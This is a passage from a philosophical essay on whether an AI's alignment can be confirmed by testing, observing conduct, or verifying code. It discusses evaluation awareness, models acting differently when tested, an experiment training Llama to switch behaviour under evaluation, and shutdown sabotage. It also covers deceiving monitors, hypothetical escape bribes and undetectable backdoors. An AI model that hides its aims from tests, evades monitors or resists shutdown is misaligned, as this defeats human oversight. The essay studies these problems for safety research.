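and the last term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, which leaves 0.5 / 0.7. Each pass multiplies the weight of "aligned" and the weight of "strategic" by the same 0.99, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the odds stay at five to two where they began. All the testing does is to eliminate the careless programs and share out their 30% between the other two possibilities. This means that every pass also makes it more likely that the program is strategic. Someone who announced after the first test that the evidence had confirmed a plot would be right in the incremental sense.

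This limit applies to evidence in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* presents a theorem on which accumulating evidence will very probably drive the probability of a false hypothesis towards zero, provided that its predictions differ from those of the true one. If two hypotheses predict exactly the same results, evidence never changes the ratio between their probabilities. *Notes to Inductive Logic*, which accompanies the article, suggests that no confirmation theory could do better.

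Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, gives a similar example with ravens. A demon always hides a white raven behind the person counting, so she only sees black ones. However many she sees, her odds for "all ravens are black" can only converge to her original odds for a world with no white ravens against a world with the demon. Most people who study birds ignore the demon because they have no reason to think anything is hiding ravens. The worry is harder to dismiss with an AI agent, because a strategic agent has a motive to hide what it wants and can observe the people testing it.

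The tests are still worth running. If the program fails the first one, the probability that it is aligned falls from 50% to 2%. The limit would be higher, at 98%, if we had started with a 50% chance that the program is aligned and only a 1% chance that it is strategic.

The limit could also be lower. Cotra's Sycophants are not strategic in the way that Schemers are, but a skilled one would pass any test that humans mark by whether they like the result. If half of the 30% in our example were Sycophants who passed as often as the aligned program, the limit would drop to 59%. Or suppose that a strategic program never slips, because passing tests is what it cares about for now, while the aligned program still makes an honest mistake one time in a hundred. Then a hundred passes in a row would leave us only 48% confident that the program was aligned, slightly less than before we started. (A really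 clever strategic program would presumably fail occasionally.)

Whether 71% is good enough depends on the stakes. At odds of five to two, relying on the program is a good bet if we would lose less than two and a half times as much by wrongly trusting it as we would gain by rightly trusting it. That might be true for a translation, but it isn't for running a power grid, let alone for a decision that could end in extinction.

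To get past the ceiling, we need an observation that is more probable if the program is aligned than if it is strategic. Suppose strategic programs recognise a test only half the time, and fail it whenever they don't recognise it. One pass would raise the probability that the program is aligned from 71% to 83%, and passing ten such tests would raise it above 99.9%. The ten tests would have to be different enough that a program which recognised one might not recognise the next. This is difficult to arrange. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) explains that tests tend to differ from real use in small, systematic ways, such as prompt formatting and the available tools, which an agent may be able to detect.

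Evidence from inside the program might also help if we knew what strategic planning looked like there. A trustworthy record of how the program was made might help too. In *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, Cotra says she doesn't yet know which tests and arguments would convince her that a model was deeply motivated not to escape human control. She calls this "the whole heart of the alignment problem."

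### Trusting other people

One objection is that the argument proves too much. Parents leave their children with babysitters, even though a babysitter can behave well in an interview because she wants the job, her references might be fake, and nobody can read her intentions in her brain. If premises like these stopped us from confirming that an AI is aligned, they would also stop us from confirming that anybody is kind, so the argument may hold AI to a standard that we never apply to each other. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) makes the related point that a universally aligned and trustworthy AI is no more realistic than a human being with those qualities.

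If "confirm" means "prove", the sceptic should accept that alignment cannot be confirmed after the fact. I can't prove that my neighbour isn't waiting for a chance to rob me. Kim Philby worked for British intelligence for more than ten years while spying for the Soviet Union, and he deceived even colleagues whose job was to catch spies. But we have good evidence about other people, and misjudging one of them usually puts much less than the whole world at risk.

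Some of this evidence comes from shared biology. A driving test takes less than an hour and doesn't check whether the candidate would deliberately run somebody over. The examiner can leave that out because she already knows that nearly all human beings would be horrified by the idea. In the calculation, she starts with a very low probability that the candidate is strategic and murderous. If there were one such candidate for every million harmless ones, the ceiling would be 99.9999%. Being human is no guarantee, however. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that good people sometimes scheme too, so an AI that resembled a good person might do the same. But we can often guess what good people are scheming for.

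Long acquaintance helps in a different way, because it provides evidence beyond recognised tests, which alone would leave us stuck below the ceiling even after thirty years. Friends see each other when they are drunk, ill or bereaved, and when one of them could have got away with something and didn't. They also hear from other people who know the same person. A false friend would have to keep up the act through all of that, and most would slip at some point, so each year without a slip is evidence that the friend is honest.

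We need less evidence that someone is good when their power is limited, although the limits are not themselves evidence of goodness. A bad babysitter can do terrible harm to one family, but she cannot harm everybody, and other people can stop her. When we give a few people a great deal of power, we rely on courts, elections and their eventual deaths, as well as on their characters. The child in Cotra's story is in danger partly because she has to hand over everything at once. By the time she is old enough to see that she chose badly, she may have no money and no way to get it back.

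People who run the received program would have none of these advantages. They would not know what its makers were like, or whether the program resembled its makers. They would have seen it act only in a box on the Moon surrounded by fusion bombs, and even a fairly unintelligent program that was scheming would recognise this as a test. The program could also copy itself if it got out.

The unlabelled model is somewhere in between. If it learned from human writing, as existing language models do, its training included our ideas of kindness and of keeping a promise, which senders on another planet might never have thought of. That makes a disastrous misunderstanding less likely. But a model could understand kindness without being motivated by it, as a con artist does, so we also need to know its motivations. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the fear that training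 will leave AIs with drives too alien to be safe. The essay says this concern has real force, but is less pessimistic than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

Optimists can point to how current models behave. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* describes today's AIs as "really nice and somewhat naive", like a very clever twelve-year-old, even though developers keep training them harder. Niceness is weak evidence of alignment on its own, because developers train models to produce answers that people like. It tells us less about a model than it would about a person who had not been trained this way. Naivety may be better evidence, because an agent has to be fairly shrewd to pass as aligned for long, but we should expect models to become less naive as they get more capable. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is also quite positive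 about the alignment of current models, but very worried about future ones.

If a million people used the unlabelled model for a week, they would have more conversations with it than anyone has with a friend in a lifetime. But most of those conversations would be small requests, which would tell us little about what the model would do with a company's bank accounts. Its power is also less limited than that of a person such as a babysitter, who can only be in one house at a time. The same weights can run in a million places at once, with any hidden flaw present in every copy.

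## What can be learned from watching how an agent behaves

According to premise 1 of the sceptic's argument, a strategic agent can match an aligned one on every test it recognises. Santos-Grueiro makes this precise. Suppose we are testing the received program in its box on the Moon. We can record the whole exchange as a history, a list (*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …) in which each *o* is something we show the program and each *a* is its response. A set of tests, which Santos-Grueiro calls an evaluation regime, lets us see only a finite part of all the histories that could occur.

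Next we need some hypotheses about the program's aims, such as that it wants to help us or that it wants to get out of the box. Each hypothesis *θ* comes with a policy π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*), which gives the probability that the program takes action *a* after history *h* if it has also noticed the signal *z*. The signal can be anything correlated with being in a test, even something subtle or unreliable, such as suspiciously tidy questions. The indistinguishability set then contains every hypothesis that assigns the same probabilities to the results of the tests in the regime.

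The theorem assumes that the testers see only a finite part of the agent's possible behaviour, that the agent's policy can depend on the signal, and that at least two hypotheses agree on everything the testers could see but differ elsewhere. It follows that no test in the regime can tell those two hypotheses apart. The proof starts from the probability of a particular test record, which is the product of the probabilities of the testers' moves and the agent's replies, averaged over the signals the agent might notice. The probability of each reply in the tests is the same under both hypotheses, so the probability of each record is also the same.

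The theorem depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. This makes the theorem hard to dispute, but it also means that the theorem can't be used to estimate how likely such a rival hypothesis is. The theorem also covers agents with no cunning, such as a program that learned to behave well only in conditions that happen to resemble our tests.

### Two demonstrations

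Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with simulated agents crossing a small grid that contains lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe route in the tests, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava. The other takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the reckless one 0.008%, so a tester going by the scores would have slightly preferred the reckless one. In real use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the reckless one 48%.

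The second demonstration uses a real language model, a small version of Meta's Llama with about three billion weights. Santos-Grueiro trained it to answer "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and "comply" when told that it was in real use. These labels stood in for full answers, and the experiment involved no harmful content. On new prompts, the model gave the intended label every time in both conditions, so an evaluator who announced every test would have seen only refusals.

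But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%), and in two thirds of cases it gave neither label. Half of the reworded announcements were meant to suggest real use, and the model answered "comply" to just one of those 1,440. Santos-Grueiro sees this as another reason to distrust test results, since they may not hold when the wording changes. A tester might find it slightly encouraging, because the switch was so crude that a few reworded prompts would have shown that something was wrong with the model, although they would hardly ever have shown what it did outside tests.

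The model is also weak evidence of how common such agents are, because Santos-Grueiro deliberately made it switch. Some people expect ordinary training to avoid this, arguing that an agent with one way of behaving is simpler than an agent with two. Santos-Grueiro answers that a small amount of standard training was enough to produce the switch. That shows training can produce two modes when the examples reward them, but not that it will do so when nobody intends it. The senders of the received program might have intended it.

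There is a more hopeful side to the mathematics. An agent can only behave differently in tests and in real use to the extent that it can tell which it is in, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

*V* is the largest difference between the probability of any kind of action in tests and its probability in real use, and *I* measures how much the agent can learn from its observations about whether it is being tested. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and the agent's only clue is right 55% of the time. Then *I* is about 0.005, and *V* is at most 0.1. An agent that never misbehaves in such tests would misbehave in real use at most 10% of the time. If the clue were worthless, the agent would misbehave equally often in both.

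However, a real chance to seize power is itself a clue that the agent is not being tested, if the tests contain nothing like it. Such chances may also be rare. If one real task in a million offered one, tests without any would look almost exactly like real use on average, and the limit would still allow the agent to take every such chance.

### Goals that fit the same behaviour

Even if we could watch an agent in every possible situation, we might not know what it wanted. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour. They pointed out that some goals fit any behaviour whatsoever. If an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, for example, everything it could do is equally good by its own standards. They were assuming that the agent always chooses the best action for its goal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann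 dropped that assumption in 2018 and showed that any conduct fits many different pairs of goals and degrees of rationality. For example:

- An agent that wants you to be well, and reasons correctly, gives you the right medicine.
- An agent that wants you to be ill, and gets everything backwards, gives you the same medicine.

An agent that maximises a reward function *R* takes the same actions as one that minimises −*R*. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that favouring the simpler explanation is not enough to determine which agent we are watching, since a perverse pairing of goal and decision method can be about as simple as a sensible one. Reversing both the goal and the decision method adds only two minus signs to the description. We interpret other people by assuming that they reason more or less as we do. If someone groans after losing at chess, we infer that he wanted to win. We would have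 much less reason to assume that an alien program reasons like us.

An agent that wants to harm us but always mistakes what helps us for what harms us is disposed to act in our interests, so it counts as aligned in the sense we are using. It would become dangerous if something corrected its reasoning. Suppose the program we received could be either this agent or one that wants to help us, and we upgrade it to make fewer mistakes. The agent that wants to help would give us better medicine, but the one that wants to harm us would start to poison us.

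### How well models recognise tests

Today's language models are quite good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether someone needed the output for a real task. A model that guessed would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use 50% of the time. These models did so 76% to 89% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the big companies did better than its predecessors. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues had tested nine models on 1,000 other transcripts and found scores of up to 83% overall, and up to 95% on transcripts of a model working as an agent.

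These scores depend on details of the method. Li and colleagues found that all the models they compared rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use. Asking a model whether something is a test may also suggest the idea to it, and nobody has ruled out that a model concealing something could answer falsely. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unprompted.

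To tell whether a model knows it is being tested, developers often look for remarks in its written reasoning, such as "this might be a test". Relying on these remarks can be badly misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked afterwards, the newer model identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. But it raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Anyone who counted only the remarks would have thought that awareness had fallen by about four fifths. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model makes such remarks in safety tests and in real traffic. This is a useful check on whether the tests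 look contrived, but the report warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so.

To study silent awareness of being tested, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it classified the situation as a test, without discussing the matter. The sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to one set of multiple-choice exam questions and in 15% of its answers to ordinary users. In staged scenarios that tempt a model to act against its employer, the sign appeared 0.2% of the time. The model seems to have responded much more to exam format than to danger or temptation. Tools for reading its internal activity could not reliably predict when the sign would appear.

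### Whether they behave differently

A model might recognise a test and still behave as usual. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to complete paperwork, such as a tax return, from a set of facts. The models distorted the facts 32.4% of the time on average, and 25.4% of the time when the instructions disclosed that this was an evaluation. Few of the individual differences were large enough to rule out chance. In a version of the task where the models had rarely distorted anything, adding an internal reporting rule that conflicted with the facts raised the rate from 1.2% to 24.8%. The conflicting rule therefore affected these models much more than being told about the evaluation did.

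Other experiments have found larger effects. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, found that a note disclosing the evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all the models. Researchers have also inserted or deleted remarks about tests in models' reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues cite one such experiment that changed how often models acted covertly, and another that made little or no difference to their answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. For the earlier Claude Haiku 4.5, however, Anthropic declined to publish full results from three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because the model had so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

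A model's awareness of its situation can make it look worse than it is, as well as better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) points out that a model may behave worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, since its actions would then have no real consequences. The same model may behave better if it works out that someone is testing its alignment. In that investigation, most of the models wondered in a majority of runs whether the internet services they were using were real.

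Training can make it harder to tell whether an agent is aligned or is behaving well because it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work in which OpenAI trained models not to scheme. The models acted covertly less often, but they also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from spotting tests more often.

The effects are generally modest in today's models, at least for misconduct such as fudging a form. That is mildly reassuring about the unlabelled model, if it resembles the models in these experiments. But these models had little to gain by fooling anyone, so we can learn almost nothing from these measurements about an agent that expects to gain a great deal, as a hostile received program would.

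### Making Bob a dictator

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an argument that does not depend on whether an agent recognises tests. They ask you to imagine that you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. As a precaution, you first make him the mock dictator of your town and watch whether he abuses his power. This is a poor test because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the real job, and because a mock dictator cannot order the army to intimidate parliament.

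The test can fail even if Bob deceives nobody. He may sincerely believe that he would be a good dictator, and a perfect lie detector would only confirm that he believes it. Likewise, an AI that has never been able to overpower its keepers may have no plan to do so and still do it once it can. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a good theory of how the AI thinks might let researchers predict this. But researchers couldn't test the theory on an AI able to overpower them before having to rely on it, and the AI's mind would probably change a great deal as it became superintelligent. They compare this with Newton's mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for everything people could test but would give the wrong results for a payload sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The advance signs of this problem were small, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

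There has to be a first time that an agent holds great power, and I think no earlier test can fully stand in for it. Earlier conduct is still evidence. Suppose Bob runs a town and is being considered to run the country. If he steals from the town, we have learned something important, and if he doesn't, he is at least a better candidate than somebody who did. How much his good conduct tells us depends on how different running the country is from running the town. If an agent gains power gradually, we can check our predictions about it at each stage, although the earlier stages can't fully test the last one.

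That step would be enormous for the received program, which would go from a box surrounded by fusion bombs to being loose on Earth. The unlabelled model may never take such a large step, because it may be too weak to overpower anyone. Its users are concerned with something more like moving it from writing code to managing a bank account, and a company can usually survive getting that wrong.

### Tests that pass for real life

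One response is to build tests that the agent can't recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers tested whether four models, working as research assistants inside an AI company, would sabotage safety research. Another AI played the user and made up the results of the commands the model ran. To make this convincing, the researchers copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

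Most of the models did no better than guessing when asked to tell a simulated session from a real one on ordinary programming tasks, and the best was correct 62% of the time. But the models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the work was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, since a sensitive task is a reason for suspicion however realistic the simulation is. They found no confirmed sabotage, but acknowledge that a model might hold back unless it was very confident of getting away with it.

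We might have an advantage at first with the received program. It would not know what normal life on Earth was like, so it could not easily spot our mistakes in faking it. But for the same reason, it would have no grounds to believe that anything we showed it was real. A patient, strategic program could wait for proof that it had been released, which we could hardly provide without releasing it.

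Fake opportunities might still keep an AI in check. If 99 out of every 100 apparent escape routes were traps, and we deleted the AI when it tried one, it might never risk trying. We would be safer, but we would learn nothing about what it wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would last. They argue that an AI that falls for fake options is weaker than one that can see real ones, and that being told you have a weapon is different from having built it yourself.

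### Real work and costly favours

People can also give an agent real work instead of simulated work and keep a record of what it does. If it has done a job *n* times without misconduct, a standard rule of thumb puts its rate of misconduct on such jobs below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, assuming that the jobs are alike and that the result of one doesn't affect the next. If the unlabelled model had answered a million small requests harmlessly, the limit for small requests would be about three in a million. If it had also managed a company's accounts without misconduct, but only ten times, the exact limit for that job would be 26%. A sensible company would start it on a small account, where misconduct would do less damage.

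The received program could also do useful work, such as designing drugs that we could put through the usual trials. After fifty years we might know a good deal about its drugs. We would know much less about what it would do if freed, because none of its jobs in confinement would involve being free. Fifty years of good behaviour would also not be hard for a program whose makers had sent it on a journey between the stars.

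We could ask the received program to design a monitor that would catch programs like itself. An aligned program should be willing to help, but a hostile one may also agree if we switch off any program that refuses. Suppose a hostile program thinks it has a 10% chance of eventually escaping, and that building the monitor would cut this to 2%. Refusing would leave it with no chance, so it builds the monitor. We learn nothing about its aims from its agreement, although we are safer if the monitor works. To learn about its aims, we would have to make refusing more attractive than agreeing for a hostile program, perhaps by promising to keep it running in its box, and it would have to believe us.

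Deletion is not much of a sacrifice either if other copies exist. A program might agree to let us delete it once it had cured our diseases, but the senders may have sent the same program to a million other stars. Anyone can likewise keep a copy of the unlabelled model's weights.

### When an agent misbehaves

Misconduct can be conclusive in a way that good conduct can't, because some bad acts can come only from a misaligned agent. For example, if the program in the box offered a guard a cure for his daughter in return for his help in killing everyone else on Earth, we would know it was misaligned.

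Real cases of apparent misalignment are usually hard to interpret, and Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often read too much into them. In one experiment, models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism, which the experimenters interpreted as self-preservation. Other researchers found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their task. A model may also be playing a role that the prompt seems to call for. Scoring can mislead too. When Gupta and colleagues had AI judges score the same answers in different ways, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. In sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues, an AI judge flagged some cases, but every one the researchers checked by hand was a false alarm.

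*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that falsely tells a user there is strong evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may not know any better, it may have learned that people like answers they agree with, or it may have a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false claim would serve. The claim is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, Shi and colleagues suggest changing the incentives to see whether the claim goes away, reading the model's reasoning, or examining its internal workings.

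People can often decide whether to trust an agent before they know why it behaves as it does. A program that poisons patients because it is confused should not run a hospital, whatever its goals are. After incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic similarly raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because it had become less certain.

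Misconduct by a program received from aliens would be useful evidence about it, if the program was careless enough to misbehave while confined. We would know so little about how it thinks that we might misunderstand its behavior and discard a good program. The guards would also have to report any misconduct, and a guard whose daughter was dying might not report the program's offer to save her.

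## Whether code or weights can be proved safe

We could also study the received program's code without running it. Mathematicians can prove things about programs that testing can't establish, such as that a sorting routine will put every list in order, including lists nobody has tried. Ideally, we would have a verifier, a program that examines any other program, always finishes, and correctly reports whether that program is aligned.

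Premise 2 of the sceptic's argument rests partly on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, rather than what their code looks like. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, a verifier can always find out whether a program is longer than a thousand lines, because that is a fact about the text, but it can't always find out whether the program will ever print the word "poison".

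### A program that contradicts its verifier

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, show how this works for alignment. They assume that we already have a judge, a function that looks at any question and answer and correctly reports whether the answer is acceptable. A program counts as aligned if the judge accepts all its answers. Now suppose someone has written a verifier *V* that can tell whether any program is aligned in this sense. We can then write a program *M′* that does the following with every question it receives:

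1. It makes a copy of its own code.
2. It runs *V* on the copy.
3. If *V* reports "aligned", *M′* answers with a plan for poisoning a lake. If *V* reports "misaligned", *M′* gives a harmless answer.

If *V* reports "aligned", it is wrong, because *M′* gives plans for poisoning lakes. If *V* reports "misaligned", it is also wrong, because all the answers are harmless. The first step is possible because programs can reproduce their own code, and on an ordinary computer *M′* can read it from memory. The assumption that *V* exists must therefore be false.

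Few programs are this perverse, but a second proof makes it look unlikely that a verifier could be right about all the others. For any program *T*, we can write a new program that runs *T* and, if *T* finishes, prints the plan for poisoning the lake. The new program is harmful only if *T* finishes. A verifier that could judge every program of this kind could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

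Both proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine's memory is limited, so a program running by itself on one must eventually either finish or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. With a big enough computer and enough time, we could find out which. Melo and colleagues accept this, but point out how much time it could take. A machine with a million bits of memory, far less than a phone has, can be in 2^1,000,000 different states, a number with about 301,000 digits.

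### Impossible or too expensive

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that considering only finite machines does not make alignment verifiable. For a fixed AI, one that does not modify itself, he concludes that no verifier can be always right, cover every case, and run fast enough to use, all at once. He finds two separate obstacles to such a verifier.

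One difficulty is computing time. Suppose we want to know only whether an agent will behave safely in one environment with a limited number of possible states, such as a simulated town. We can find out by checking everything that could happen there. But in the worst case this problem is "PSPACE-hard", which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. Gumbau Mezquita compares the problem to chess, which has about 10^44 positions. A computer that examined a billion billion positions a second would need about three billion billion years to get through them.

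The other obstruction is a real impossibility, and it arises when we ask whether the agent is safe in every finite environment, however large. If we search through larger and larger environments, we will eventually find one where the agent misbehaves if any exists, but the search will never end if the agent is safe in all of them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no general method can do better, so we would have no reliable way to tell whether a search that has found nothing so far will ever end.

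The impossibility result holds only if the environment can be arbitrarily large. We don't know exactly what the received program would encounter on Earth, but we could agree on some enormous upper limit on the environment's size. Checking the program would then be possible in principle, but in the worst case it would take an astronomical amount of computation. This makes little difference to people who have to decide within a century, but it matters for research because the computation may be manageable for a particular program.

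Neural networks can be hard to check because there can be so many cases. Many networks consist of units that either pass on a signal or output zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a simple formula that is easy to check. But 300 units have 2^300 on-off combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that checking even simple properties of such networks is "NP-complete", so any known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an even worse result for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but notes that these are all worst cases.

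A language model that can write out unlimited reasoning before answering can, in theory, carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to it. If its developers limit the length of that reasoning, we could in principle test every input, but for prompts of a thousand eight-bit characters there are 2^8000 inputs, or about 10^2408. If someone runs the model as an agent in an open-ended loop, testing every input no longer works even in principle, unless they also limit the number of rounds.

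Agarwal combines these results with two others into a trilemma, in which a verifier can have any two of reliability, full coverage and speed, but not all three. One step in the argument is unconvincing. Swapping two units in a network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but none of the outputs. Agarwal argues that two networks with identical outputs can still differ in alignment, because their internal structure determines how they will act in new conditions. But the evidence for this comes from networks that behaved alike in training and differently elsewhere. Two networks that give the same output for every possible input can't differ in new conditions, so they are equally aligned in our sense. Even so, the amount of computation that verification requires remains an obstacle.

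*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and claims that, under general conditions, impossibility results for perfect safety still hold if we tolerate a small error rate. This can't be true of every kind of error, since testing a program on a large random sample of ordinary inputs can put an upper limit on our estimate of how often it errs on them.

### Programs that come with reasons

The standard reply to Rice's theorem is that it concerns arbitrary programs, and nobody needs a method that works for all of them. Suppose someone offers us this program for adding two numbers, *a* and *b*:

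- It runs some other machine *T* for *a* steps.
- If *T* has halted by then, it returns *a* + *b* − 1.
- Otherwise, it returns *a* + *b*.

The program adds correctly for all numbers only if *T* never halts. If *T* searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, we would have to settle the conjecture before we could verify the program. Testing might not help either, because if *T* halts after a trillion steps, the program gives the right answer whenever *a* is less than a trillion.

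So no verifier can decide, for every program, whether it adds, but as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed, engineers can still build reliable calculators. An engineer who wants a program that adds writes "return *a* + *b*" and knows why it works, instead of picking programs at random and trying to find out what they do. If a design depends on whether *T* halts, she tries another. She can also use a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know", since Rice's theorem only rules out one that always gives a definite and correct answer. When the verifier answers "don't know", she rewrites the program.

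Larger programs can work the same way. Melo and colleagues suggest starting with a few components that people have proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. This yields infinitely many programs, each with a proof of safety. They conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of trying to establish afterwards that an arbitrary system is aligned.

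This is a good reply, but it helps makers much more than recipients. The engineer can choose among designs, while recipients of a finished program can only accept or reject it. She also knows the reasons behind her design. Suppose she used the strange adding program but made *T* a simple loop that obviously runs forever. If she then scrambled the code and sent it to us without an explanation, it would still add correctly, but we would have to rediscover why. We could protect ourselves from bad programs by rejecting any for which a verifier answers "don't know", but we might then reject every interesting program. Senders who wanted to deceive us could also deliberately fill their program with puzzles like *T*.

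Recipients may still be able to understand the particular program they receive, since Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out. Security researchers have worked out what a great deal of malicious software does, even though its authors tried to hide it. Recipients could also learn how the program works and write their own version. As its makers, they could then use the engineer's methods.

The makers of the unlabelled model probably couldn't use these proof methods. Its weights came out of training, so the makers have no chain of reasons to build a proof from. They may know a lot about how they made the model, but they are only slightly better placed to prove it safe than someone who downloads the file.

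### Backdoors that nobody can find

A thorough search can't always substitute for a proof of safety, because some networks can contain backdoors that are provably undetectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants instructions for changing a few digits of the amount they request so that the network approves the loan. Without the company's secret key, the bank can't detect the backdoor, and the network appears to work well.

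Goldwasser and her co-authors prove two main results about when the bank could detect this. The first covers a bank that can only give the network inputs and see its outputs. A dishonest maker can add a backdoor to any such classifier, and no efficient method will find a single input on which the original and the altered version differ. Like most of cryptography, this result depends on the assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

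The second result is that even a bank with white-box access, including all the weights and the training data, has no efficient way to tell the backdoored network from one trained honestly. A method is efficient if the time it takes doesn't grow explosively with the size of the network. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. It applies only to one simple type of network, whose single hidden layer starts out random and doesn't change in training. The paper has a version for another type of single-layer network, based on a different assumption. Nobody has proved either assumption, although cryptographers rely on the hardness of lattice problems to protect data against future quantum computers.

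For networks of this type, the theorem also implies that letting the verifier answer "don't know" doesn't help. A fast verifier must approve honest and backdoored networks at almost the same rate, because otherwise we could use it to tell them apart. One strict enough to reject nearly all backdoored networks would therefore reject nearly all honest ones too.

Later work has both weakened and strengthened this result. According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, the key in the lattice version gives its owner no real advantage, since other people can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well. In its place they offer a different backdoor, for networks with many layers. It lets the maker change any input substantially while the network's output stays almost the same, and no one without the key can efficiently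 find such pairs of inputs. Their proof also relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, and the network has to meet three conditions:

- Its first layer is random, compresses the input, and stays fixed during training.
- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Even someone with unlimited computing power could hardly tell these networks from honest ones, because honest networks of this type also contain such pairs. The dishonest maker just knows where to find them. Two makers could in principle produce the same file, with only one of them holding the key. We would then learn nothing about the backdoor even from a perfect inspection of the weights, because the backdoor would consist of what that maker knew.

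These white-box theorems don't cover a language model trained in the ordinary way. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier extension to language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is far from practical, and even its honest models have to contain scrambled circuits. So there is no proof either way about whether the unlabelled model could hide a backdoor from everyone who inspects it.

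Some backdoors are easier to deal with, such as those an outsider plants by slipping mislabelled examples into an honest developer's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the secret gets in only through the labels, a defender with white-box access can reconstruct the rule that triggers the backdoor. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and can then run the attacker's training procedure on them. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it was also too hard for the model to learn, so the attack fails. But the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, and the proof doesn't apply to makers who control the weights directly, as the senders of the received program would.

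We might also try to catch a trigger when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game in which the defender sees one input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. The defender can usually succeed if the trigger is chosen at random, the function belongs to a class that computers can learn efficiently from examples, and the attacker has changed it on few enough inputs. For programs in general, no fast defence works, again under cryptographic assumptions. Attackers who choose the trigger themselves can make the backdoor undetectable, and alien senders would presumably choose their own.

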